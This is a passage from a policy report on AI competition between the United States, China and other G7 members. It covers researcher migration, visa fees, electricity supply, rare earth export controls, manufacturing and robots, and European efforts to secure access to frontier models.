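American laboratories rely far more on people from abroad. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* finds that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated in another country. China was the most common country of origin, with 50 people, followed by India with 14 and Britain with 10. Seven of the first 11 recruits Meta publicly named for its new superintelligence laboratory were of Chinese origin, according to Tech Buzz China. These figures cover prominent researchers, and ordinary engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic could have quite different backgrounds.

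Most leading researchers of Chinese origin who come to the United States stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who were working there in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Among the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

But the few who leave can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot. Tech Buzz China counts at least five senior people who left American laboratories for Chinese ones in 2025 and 2026.

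Employing foreign staff also exposes a laboratory to rules about who may use its models. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models barred foreign employees, as well as foreign customers, from using them.

### Visas and the fall in arrivals

Fewer researchers are now arriving. Zeki's measure of net flow, arrivals minus departures, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures appear to be monthly averages over a year. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 AI authors and inventors in 2022, its best year, and 312 in 2025.

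Stanford HAI's summary describes an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of people moving to the United States, including an 80% fall in the last year. But its chart shows net flow, so some of the decline could come from more people leaving. A database built on published work may also register newcomers late, which would exaggerate the latest drop.

In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes a business professor who warned that the fee could hurt American innovation. A large AI company can pay that much for a well-known researcher, but a university or small start-up may not be able to do so for someone who has just finished a doctorate, and the next well-known researchers will come from that group.

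The fee came too late to explain most of the fall in 2025 or much of the drop in students. Foreign enrolment in science and engineering at American institutions fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. The main cause was a 24% drop in master's students from India. Any effect of the fee on AI researchers should show up more clearly in the figures for 2026.

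Chinese researchers had reasons to avoid the United States well before the fee. From 2018, Washington imposed or proposed limits on student visas, and prosecutors brought cases against Chinese researchers that often failed. ICAS's *Coming Home* cites a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent, 61% of whom had considered leaving the United States. Across all fields, about 900 such scientists left in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021, and the share of them who went to China rose from 48% to 67%.

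ICAS also compares a recent survey, in which Chinese students were split roughly evenly between staying and going home, with a stay rate of 87% a decade earlier. That comparison is weaker because it compares what students intend to do with what earlier graduates did. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of 87 out of 100 suggests that AI researchers already established in America have mostly stayed despite the pressure.

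### Canada, Britain and France

Canada, Britain and France together have about 84,600 of the AI authors and inventors in Zeki's data, equal to 38% of the American total. Canada has 76 per 100,000 people, more than the United States, while Britain has 50 and France 27. Just over half of those in Britain hold doctorates, the highest share of any country in the data.

Canada attracted many researchers around 2020, but in 2025 it had a net loss of about 85, if Zeki's figures are monthly averages. On the same assumption, Britain had a net gain of about 62, and France's gains and losses were almost equal. The published figures do not include Russia, which has lost researchers to emigration.

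Many people in these countries work for American companies without moving to America. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Google DeepMind is still based there. Meta opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, and Google has research teams in Toronto and Montreal. MacroPolo records both where researchers work and where their employers have their headquarters, so a Google researcher in London counts as British by workplace and American by employer. Counts by workplace understate how many researchers work for American firms. Counts by employer overstate what the American government can rely on, because Britain can regulate a laboratory in London whoever owns it.

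### Whether China lacks only chips

Liang Wenfeng argued in July 2024 that China's problem was the bans on advanced chips. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said. The talent figures partly support him, since China trains about half of the leading researchers and keeps most of them. DeepSeek also built models close to the American ones with a largely domestic staff. Chan likewise credits Chinese laboratories with genuine innovations that American researchers recognise.

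But Liang had a hedge fund's backing, while other Chinese start-ups are short of capital, as Chan points out. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies also still seem to value experience in America, judging by Moonshot and the senior people they have hired back.

The rival view is that immigration is America's main advantage. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the country has been exceptionally good at attracting and keeping able Chinese researchers, and that shutting them out hurts the United States more than it hurts China. In 2019, researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked at American institutions made up about 16% of the leading group. Had they all worked in China, the American share would have been 43% instead of 59%, and China's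 27% instead of 11%.

By 2022 the actual shares were 42% and 28%. Nearly all of those researchers had stayed in America, but China had still gained about as much ground as it would have if they had all gone home, because it had produced many new researchers and kept them.

That shift has not yet closed the gap in models, which widened in late 2026 even though few researchers were arriving in the United States. Compute explains the present lead better than immigration does, and it helps attract researchers, who need chips for their experiments. A shortage of new arrivals would take years to do damage, since a student who does not come in 2025 might have led a research team in the 2030s.

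China probably has enough researchers to stay close behind the United States, and more chips would help it sooner than more people would. The United States has the chips but trains less than a fifth of the leading researchers. If arrivals from abroad stay as low as they were in 2025, American companies will have to hire more Americans or do more of their research in cities such as London and Toronto.

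## Electricity, raw materials and manufacturing

Besides researchers and chips, AI companies need power stations, transformers, cable and metals. The United States is much slower than China at producing more of these.

Industrial capacity is the ability to raise physical output quickly. It differs from current output because it includes an idle power station that could soon run at full power, but not a factory that already runs day and night. Wealth and technical skill do not guarantee it. The G7 accounts for about 45% of the world economy, but a rich buyer still has to wait if the only maker of a machine has a full order book. American engineers design the best AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make nearly all of them.

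### Electricity

Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts (GW) of data centres fitted with the best American hardware. That is more than twice their figure for the United States and over nine times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in 2025. The estimate counts only steady supply that costs no more than $80 per megawatt-hour and is left over after normal growth in demand from other users. It includes power that data centres generate for themselves and allows for current backlogs in transformers and gas turbines.

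Much of China's surplus comes from underused coal plants. China has recently added about 100 GW of coal capacity a year, and most of its plants run well under half the time. If three years' worth of these new plants, or 300 GW, ran 80% of the time instead of 50%, they would supply another 90 GW on average, three times the 2025 capacity of the world's AI data centres. China would burn much more coal but would not need to build new plants.

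The figure of 280 GW assumes American hardware, most of which China cannot buy. Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system to do the same computing, so with Chinese hardware this electricity would do the work of about 110 GW in American data centres. The American figure must be below 140 GW, since 280 GW is more than twice as large. After this correction, China's supply is close to the American one, and at least 80% of it. Goujon and colleagues conclude that China would still have enough electricity to match American compute in 2030.

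That conclusion depends on the ratio of 2.5, which compares systems from early 2025. Goujon and colleagues assume the ratio will roughly hold until 2030. If Nvidia's systems improve faster than Huawei's and it reaches four, the same electricity will be equivalent to only 70 GW.

For now, China has far too few chips to use so much power. In 2025 the world's AI data centres had about 1.5 kilowatts of capacity for each H100-equivalent sold. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If each needs 2.5 times the 2025 average, together they would need a little over 3 GW, about 1% of the 280 GW. Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 34 GW at the 2025 average, more than the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in 2025. The real figure is lower because Nvidia's newer chips use less power for the same work, but American companies clearly have to find far more new electricity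 than Chinese ones.

A new power station or data centre needs a site, permits, equipment from suppliers with long backlogs, and a grid connection, for which there is a queue. Goujon and colleagues expect these obstacles to prevent large additions to the American grid through 2030 beyond those companies have already planned. Until then, the country will have to get more out of its existing gas plants, coal plants and power lines. Advanced nuclear reactors, geothermal plants and long-duration storage could ease the shortage in the 2030s, but developers have yet to bring them to commercial scale.

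The inefficiency of Chinese hardware matters more abroad than at home. In a country short of electricity, a customer with a fixed supply would get two and a half times as much computing from Nvidia's system as from Huawei's. China may try to compensate by selling clean energy equipment with its data centres. But a large data centre needs power around the clock, which solar panels and wind turbines cannot provide by themselves.

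### Why China refines most strategic minerals

China is more dominant in refining, which turns ore into a pure metal or compound, than in mining. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the International Energy Agency (IEA) has assessed, with an average share of 70%, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). Indonesia is the leading refiner of the other, nickel.

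China's share is even higher for rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are hard to separate because they are chemically similar. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the strongest permanent magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps these magnets strong when they get hot. Manufacturers use the magnets in car motors, phones, robots and chipmaking machines. In 2024 China did about 60% of the world's mining of the rare earths used in magnets and 91% of the refining. It also made 94% of the magnets, up from about half two decades earlier.

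China owes this position as much to demand as to supply. According to Goujon and colleagues, Chinese factories accounted for more than half of world demand for copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and magnet rare earths in 2024. Refiners therefore have little reason to build anywhere but in China, close to their customers.

Competitors also face higher costs. The IEA finds that refineries outside the dominant country cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Only one supplier outside China sells machines for an important technique used to make high-performance magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Many rare earth ores contain uranium and thorium, and few countries have facilities for handling the radioactive waste.

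Some strategic minerals, such as germanium, are by-products of zinc, copper or lead, so their output depends on those industries. China raised its share of the world's copper smelting capacity from about 15% in 2005 to 50% in 2025. Smelters now compete so hard for scarce ore that the benchmark fee they charge mining companies fell to zero in 2026. In 2025, smelters in China ran at about 85% of capacity and those elsewhere at less than 70%. The spare capacity outside China could shrink, because smelters that earn no fees may close, which would also end their supply of by-products.

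Refining is still becoming more concentrated. Excluding rare earths, the top refining country's average share rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated because of new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia.

### The rare earth rule of October 2025

China has become more willing to use this position. In December 2024, after Washington extended its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe slowed production or temporarily closed factories.

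On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce announced a much broader rule, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), that would apply to goods made outside China. A company anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the item's value. The rule also covered the metal targets chipmakers use to deposit thin films, and items that foreign companies made with Chinese rare earth technology.

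Suppose a German company makes a $1,000 motor assembly with $2 of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets. The dysprosium is 0.2% of the value, which is above the threshold, so the company would need Beijing's permission to sell the assembly to a customer in Ohio. It would not need permission if the dysprosium were worth 50 cents. Each seller would also have to give the next buyer a statement of the Chinese content, so that companies further down the supply chain would know they needed a licence.

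The ministry would, in principle, refuse all exports to foreign military users. It would decide case by case on items for making logic chips at 14 nm or below and memory chips with 256 or more layers, and on items for AI research with potential military uses. Beijing would thus have had a say over supplies to the world's most advanced chip factories, none of which are in China.

Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* likens China's rule to the foreign direct product rule that Washington applies to chipmaking machines. ASML was worried enough to press Dutch and American allies for alternatives. However, expensive goods can more easily stay under a percentage threshold. An EUV machine would need to contain more than $150,000 of Chinese rare earths to reach the 0.1% threshold. Spare motors and magnets could reach it much more easily when shipped separately.

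The IEA estimates that China could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside its borders at risk if it fully applied the rule. This is the value of the cars, electronics and other goods that depend on the materials, and actual losses would probably be much smaller. The main danger is a shortage, because a carmaker that cannot get rare earth magnets may have to stop its production line. Higher prices would matter less, since rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value and tripling their price would add just 0.1% to its cost.

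The rule would be difficult to enforce, since Chinese officials cannot inspect a shipment from Osaka to Texas. Goujon and colleagues think large-scale enforcement may be impossible, but that the threat of action against selected companies could be enough to influence other governments. That seems likely, because a manufacturer that depends on Chinese magnets would risk a great deal by ignoring Beijing.

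### What happened when the suspension ran out

China never applied the rule to foreign-made goods. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025 and agreed on a trade truce. In November, before that part of the rule was due to take effect, China suspended it for a year. Because China suspended the rule instead of repealing it, it could still threaten to apply it in later negotiations.

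On 9 November 2026, as the year ended, China's Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension of the October controls by only two months, until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended a separate suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The trade truce also expires on 10 January. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

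Many restrictions remain despite the suspensions. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, notes in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and may not sell to American military users. The truce also left in place the April 2025 licence requirements for seven rare earths, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* (November 2025). In the first half of 2026 gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

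### Factories, robots, drones and batteries

China accounts for about 28% of the world's manufacturing value added, which is the value of what factories produce minus the cost of the materials and parts they buy. The United States has about 17%, the eurozone 15% and Japan 5%, according to World Bank data cited in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). The American share was 22% in 2004, and China's has more than tripled since then. *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world* (Lyu and Chen, 2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, puts China's share at nearly 30% in 2025.

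These shares probably understate China's physical output, because Chinese goods are often cheaper. Goujon and colleagues cite a Chinese company whose precision gears for robot joints match those of its leading foreign rivals but sell for 30% less. Its gears therefore count for less in the value statistics than the same number of foreign gears, even though they go into just as many robots.

ITIF's *New study finds US share of global manufacturing fall to 11 percent* (2025) cites a United Nations projection that the American share will fall further, to 11 percent by 2030. That looks too pessimistic, at least by the World Bank's measure, because the share would have to fall more in a few years than it did in the previous two decades.

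Robot installations show where companies are investing in new production. The table gives figures for 2025 from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| Germany | Just under 25,000 | −8% |
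| Italy | 7,800 | −11% |
| France | 4,500 | −8% |
| Canada | 4,000 | +5% |

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots. The six G7 members in the table together installed about 116,000, a third of China's total. The federation's announcement gives no figure for Britain. Popa (2026) reported in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that installations in the EU as a whole fell by 11%.

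Other countries still make many of the robots that China installs. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of them in 2025, or 55%, down from 57% a year earlier. Foreign suppliers' sales in China grew by about a quarter, faster than Chinese suppliers' sales. China's share of world robot exports more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, but Goujon and colleagues still place the G7+ well ahead of China in industrial robots.

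China's lead is much larger in drones, which the war in Ukraine has made militarily important. Goujon and colleagues give China 3.8 out of 4 for drones and the entire G7+ only 0.2. A score of 2 means half of world supply and 4 means all of it, so these scores correspond to shares of about 95% and 5%. They probably reflect mainly the civilian market, where the Shenzhen company DJI dominates. DJI could buy nearly every part from suppliers in its own city, which let it test new designs quickly and then mass-produce them at low prices.

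The same suppliers now make motors, sensors and batteries for humanoid robots. Goujon and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that building Tesla's Optimus robot without Chinese parts would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. Tesla can design the robot, but it would struggle to make it cheaply without China.

China also accounts for at least 80% of world production at many stages of the battery supply chain. It makes at least 95% of the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, which make up half of the world's new electric car batteries. South Korea is the leading producer of battery materials outside China, but it mostly makes a different, nickel-based kind and imports some of the ingredients from China.

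Companies have been slow to move production out of China. Between 2017 and 2023, China's share of world smartphone exports fell only from 50% to 47%, although its factory labour costs more than twice as much as Vietnam's. Some Western companies are still expanding in China. Lyu and Chen report that Airbus opened a second A320 assembly line in Tianjin in October 2025. Many factories in China therefore work for foreign companies, but Beijing controls exports whoever owns the factory or the brand.

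The US government regards China's manufacturing capacity as an unfair trade problem. On 25 November 2026, it announced plans for tariffs on major trading partners over excess capacity, including a 20% rate for China, Alaska Native News reported. Excess capacity depresses prices and loses money, but it lets a country raise output quickly in a crisis. China also depends on foreign buyers to keep these factories busy, which gives the United States and its allies some leverage.

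### How soon allies could fill the gaps

American allies could supply much of what the United States lacks, probably starting with grid equipment, because expanding an existing factory should take less time than opening a mine. Japanese and South Korean companies already make transformers and generators and are preparing to expand production. But Goujon and colleagues do not say when the extra equipment would arrive, and in their pessimistic scenario for 2035 allied production grows too slowly to relieve the shortage. Copper could become another constraint, since transformers and power cables need a lot of it and the IEA projects that supply will fall about 25% short of demand in 2035.

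Minerals will take longer, because new rare earth mines outside China take about eight years on average, according to the IEA. A mine announced at the end of 2026 would typically open near the end of 2034. Projects already under way will deliver sooner. Australia, which already mines rare earths, is expanding its refining, as are the United States and Malaysia. Canada has a small germanium production network with the United States and Belgium. Goujon and colleagues suggest that hyperscalers, which need huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, could help it grow by agreeing to buy germanium in advance.

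More mines will not be enough, because companies are planning too few refineries and magnet factories. Outside China, existing and planned refineries could handle only about two-thirds of the rare earths that mines are due to produce in 2035, and planned magnet factories only a third. The rest would probably have to go to China for processing. Magnet factories that opened in the United States and Estonia in 2025 are helping, and France and Japan are cooperating on a refinery at Lacq in south-western France.

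The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion over ten years, a modest sum for economies as large as the G7's. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion in public finance to critical minerals of all kinds in 2025, over four times as much as in 2023, but they have been slow to pay it out. Total investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025. Investors have reason to hesitate, because a refinery with running costs 50% above its Chinese competitors' could fail as soon as prices drop. The IEA therefore recommends that governments guarantee minimum prices or buyers for some projects.

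Goujon and colleagues expect China to keep substantial leverage over critical minerals until at least the end of the decade, even if diversification goes well. China is likely to remain short of advanced chips for about as long, so each side can withhold something the other cannot quickly replace. Stockpiles would help sooner than new mines. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries outside the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total. But much of the material would have to come from China, so the cheapest time to buy it is while Beijing's strictest controls are suspended.

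## What each G7 member brings

Several G7 members could help relieve American shortages of grid equipment and minerals, and some also provide parts of the chip supply chain. The United States produces a little over half of the G7's economic output but more than nine tenths of its notable AI models, and American AI companies attract a similar share of the group's private AI investment.

### How unequal the group is

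The table's investment figures and counts of notable models come from Stanford HAI. The model counts use Epoch AI's list of models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or drew many citations. The number of servers comes from *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note (Haag, 2025). The Japanese bank MUFG compiled the capital spending projections from several research firms.

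| | Notable AI models, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 ($ billion) | Installed servers, 2024 (million) | Projected AI capital spending, 2025–26 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 285.9 | 33.4 | 850 |
| Britain | 1 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 70 |
| France | 1 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 50 |
| Canada | 1 | 4.3 | 1.2 | No figure |
| Germany | 0 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Japan | None listed | 1.1 | 2.2 | 150 |
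| Italy | 0 | Under 1 | No figure | 15 |
| American share of the G7 | 94% | 93–94% | 77%, without Italy | 74%, without Canada |
| EU, all 27 members | 1 | 15 at most | No figure | At least 104 |

The American shares are calculated without the EU row because it overlaps with France, Germany and Italy. The EU's investment figure is the European total minus Britain's, so it includes non-EU countries such as Switzerland.

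AI companies in the other six members together raised about $20 billion in 2025, half of what OpenAI raised in a single round that year. The gap is growing. According to Stanford HAI, private investment rose by 160% in the United States in 2025 and by 7% in Europe. The American lead is smaller when measured by the number of newly funded AI companies instead of dollars. The American share is then 79%, and Britain had more of these companies (172) than China (161).

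The count of one notable model for Britain almost certainly understates the work done there, because Google released 12 of the year's notable models and Google DeepMind is based in London.

Capital spending looks more evenly spread, probably because the projections count money where it is spent, regardless of who spends it. Google, for example, plans to spend $6.4 billion on data centres and other cloud infrastructure in Germany between 2026 and 2029. MUFG's figure for Japan is more than a hundred times the country's private AI investment, but the two measure different things, since private investment mostly funds young companies and capital spending pays for buildings and hardware. The projections are also the roughest numbers in the table because they mix forecasts from several firms.

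The server count also overstates the smaller members' AI capacity, because it includes machines that run email and banking. The gap in known AI clusters is much wider. In July 2025, known clusters in the EU had about 85,000 H100-equivalents and those in the United States had 1.4 million, according to data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. Huawei's single site at Horinger had nearly as much capacity as the known EU clusters a year later. The list behind these figures covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the EU and US totals are both too low, but the ratio of 17 to one is probably the right order of magnitude.

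Plans recorded by mid-2025 would hardly change that ratio. If all announced projects were built, the United States would have about 41 million H100-equivalents in known clusters by 2030 and the EU 2.6 million, which is still 16 to one. Nearly 90% of the EU's total would be added in 2028, so a delay to a few projects would leave it with very little.

Germany, Japan and France used to be among the leaders in scientific supercomputing. According to Epoch AI, they now play a marginal role in AI clusters, largely because most of the technology companies that build such clusters are American.

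The members are much closer in how widely they use AI. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, cited by Haag, adoption ranged from 50% in Canada and Japan to 60% in Italy, with the United States at 53%. Official business statistics put Germany (19.8%) ahead of the United States (9.4%) in 2025, but the comparison understates US use relative to Germany's because the US survey covers the past two weeks and the European one the past year. The other six members are still substantial customers for AI, though they make very little of it.

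### What the United States gets from the others

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and counts what a country's companies supply separately from what comes from its territory. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one comes from Switzerland itself. A government can regulate suppliers of either kind, but having them does not give it control.

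Japan supplies a few elements in each of many layers of the supply chain. These include photoresist, Tokyo Electron's chipmaking machines and some products that are easy to overlook. For example, Ajinomoto, a food company best known for its seasoning, makes nearly all of the insulating film used in the packages of advanced processors.

Germany's strength is narrower. ASML's EUV machines need mirrors from Zeiss and a laser from Trumpf, both German companies, and ASML has no other source for either. But Germany comes last in a ranking by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, of how attractive countries are for building AI data centres, because projects take longest there. Speed outweighs everything else in this ranking, since a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than even a doubling of electricity prices.

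Canada places third or fourth in the same ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Developers there have announced sites of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, though developers often build less than they announce at this scale. Canada also produces germanium with American and Belgian partners. Canadian research helped create the AI industry. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, came from the University of Toronto. Ilya Sutskever, one of its three creators, later co-founded OpenAI.

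Britain's most valuable contribution to the United States, apart from Google DeepMind, is probably its ability to test models. Its AI Security Institute worked with its American counterpart on the hacking tests of Kimi K3. The United States could expand its own testing staff, so British help is more convenient than necessary. But American results are more credible abroad when a second government laboratory reaches similar ones, especially when the model is Chinese.

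France has spare electricity, which American developers badly need. It exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, mostly from nuclear plants. That is an average of about 10 gigawatts, a third of the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in 2025. Neighbouring countries buy this power now, so building many data centres in France would leave them with less.

Italy contributes least to AI itself. It ranks lowest in the G7 on all four international AI and innovation indices that Haag compares. It matters mainly as a customer, with a large manufacturing industry that installed more robots in 2025 than France's.

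Governments don't always recognise which of these positions are valuable. Liu and Turobov draw on a review of 117 policy documents, most of them national. About a third of all references to parts of the supply chain concern four subjects: public subsidies, standards bodies, rules on where data are kept, and national datasets. The documents never mention a third of the 137 supply-chain elements. A minister who reads only such documents could conclude that the country has nothing Washington needs, even if one of its factories makes something that no American company can replace.

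### Attempts at independent capacity

Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer of general AI models. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). That is a very large sum for a European start-up, but Anthropic had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion a year earlier.

The other main attempt is a merger between Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany, which signed an agreement on 16 September 2026. Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, presents the merger as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic. It still needed approval from regulators. The combined company will be called Cohere, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal's reported value is $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B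 deal*). Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, will invest €500 million and provide computing power through its cloud business. Schwarz is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. A consortium backed by the Canadian government may add $3 billion, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026).

The merged company is barely a rival to the American laboratories. Cohere's recurring revenue was $240 million a year, and Aleph Alpha earned less than €1 million in 2023. Aleph Alpha has stopped trying to build frontier models and now makes software that fits AI into a customer's existing systems. The merged company sells control. Cohere advertises secure and governable AI, and a bank or ministry can run Cohere's models on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off. Many customers will accept a weaker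 model in return, but those who want AI for advanced research or for finding flaws in software may not.

Public programmes are smaller still. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Meta alone planned $125 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). By October the plan had grown to as much as $145 billion, Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. At that rate, Meta would spend the equivalent of the gigafactory fund in about two months.

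By June 2026 the EU had scaled down even this plan. The Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed law meant to make data centres quicker to build, had been delayed repeatedly. AI Frontiers attributes both setbacks to the difficulty of keeping pace with the United States. More ordinary causes, such as high energy costs, slow planning and capital markets still divided along national lines, also hold the EU back.

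The other members' public computers let university researchers and small companies run experiments they could not otherwise afford, but a frontier developer would need far more computing power. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. ABCI 3.0, a Japanese state research machine that started in January 2025, has 6,128 H200s. Each has roughly the computing power of 5,000 to 6,000 H100s. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030. In 2024, Canada committed C$2 billion to public machines, private data centres and help with companies' computing bills.

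European governments have also bought little AI so far. Their public contracts for AI came to about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion of this, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. American public spending over the same years was $20.4 billion, but that includes grants as well as contracts. Spending has picked up lately, and Germany awarded two fifths of its twelve-year total in 2024 alone.

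All these machines and most of the planned ones use American chips, and Europe is a long way from replacing them with its own. MUFG estimates that SiPearl's Rhea1, a European processor, has a processing performance (the measure used in US export limits) of under 200, against about 15,800 for the H200. The comparison is harsh because Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor for supercomputers, not an AI chip, but Europe has no AI chip of its own to compare instead.

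### Frontier models or guaranteed access

The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models made an old European argument urgent. Some politicians want Europe, or individual countries, to develop their own frontier models. Their opponents think the money would be better spent on securing access to American models and a stronger place in the supply chain.

Those who want their own models point out that access to American ones depends on decisions in Washington. The risk grows as ministries, hospitals and power companies build foreign models into their work. Few have done so yet, and AI Frontiers describes this as a narrow window for acting. Late access is also a security risk, because whoever gets a powerful model first can find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. The EU obtained Anthropic's Mythos about two months after a group of American organisations did. A model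 whose weights were stored on a European computer would at least avoid that delay.

A frontier model would be expensive for a European government to build, and Meta's experience suggests that money may not be enough. Meta has not matched OpenAI or Anthropic, despite a budget larger than Germany's defence spending. A European government would start later and spend less, with fewer people who have trained a frontier model.

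Even with its own frontier model, Europe would keep much of its dependence on the United States, because developers would train the model on Nvidia chips. The US government has restricted European access to those chips before. The Biden-era rule on AI chips, which lasted until May 2025, gave western European countries better access than much of eastern Europe. A country that had its own model but could not get more chips could keep using that model, but would fall behind once it needed a new one.

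Most users would lose little from a short interruption, because many office and programming tasks don't need the strongest model and open-weight alternatives are only months behind. But the best of those alternatives are mostly Chinese. A German ministry that switches to Kimi because it cannot get Claude replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one, although nobody can withdraw a model once the ministry has downloaded it.

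Europe could instead become too useful to cut off. AI Frontiers proposes that it build data centres quickly and rent them to American developers. There is clearly demand, since Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for xAI's computing capacity. A laboratory that earns money in Europe and runs its models there would have strong reasons to oppose restrictions. AI Frontiers points out that Washington let Nvidia sell chips to China partly because China was an important market.

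This argument seems weaker than it looks, because the American government makes the decision, not the companies. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign customers in June and still had to comply. Europe would also host a fairly small part of the industry. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have 21 gigawatts of AI compute by 2031, a smaller share of the world total than the roughly 11% it forecasts for countries outside the United States, China and Europe. Washington could tolerate temporarily losing that much capacity more easily than losing Zeiss's mirrors.

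The existing suppliers have stronger leverage, but using it would also hurt them. If Germany or Japan held back parts for chipmaking machines, its own companies would lose sales and the resulting chip shortage would reach its own data centres within months. The threat is most credible when several governments make it together. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that the European countries coordinate with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, but acknowledges that the channels for doing so hardly exist.

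The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* proposes assessing how exposed a country would be if it lost a technology, how much the technology matters, and whether the country could realistically build it, use its position in the supply chain or find other suppliers. Frontier AI models score high on exposure and importance for every G7 member, so the case for action is strong, but no member except the United States meets the feasibility criterion on its own. Private investment in AI across the other six members in 2025 equalled about two months of Meta's planned spending for 2026.

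A joint programme is less far-fetched. AI Frontiers suggests following the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together because none of them wanted to pay for it alone. But a fighter can stay in service for decades, while a frontier model is out of date within a year, so partners would repeatedly have to agree on a new budget and on who gets the work. The Eurofighter also took about twenty years to get from the first agreements to regular service.

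AI Frontiers recommends both investing in European models and partnering with American companies. Access and computing power should probably come first, since money is limited. An agreement giving early access to those who defend hospitals and power grids would help within months and cost little. Data centres keep some of their value whichever models run on them. Mistral and Cohere can afford to build open-weight models a year or so behind the frontier, which would give governments a fallback that is neither American nor Chinese. These models would not give Europe a lead in anything, which may disappoint voters who were promised sovereignty.

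## American control over allies' access to frontier models

Companies and ministries in the other G7 countries use American models widely. In June 2026 they learned that the US government could cut off their access to two of the best ones overnight. They regained access less than three weeks later. Whether this exposed a serious weakness depends on what counts as dependence.

### What it means to depend on a model

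A country's dependence on a foreign model varies with what its users would lose if access stopped, how soon they would lose it, and what they could use instead. A country can use a model heavily without depending on it if a good substitute is available.

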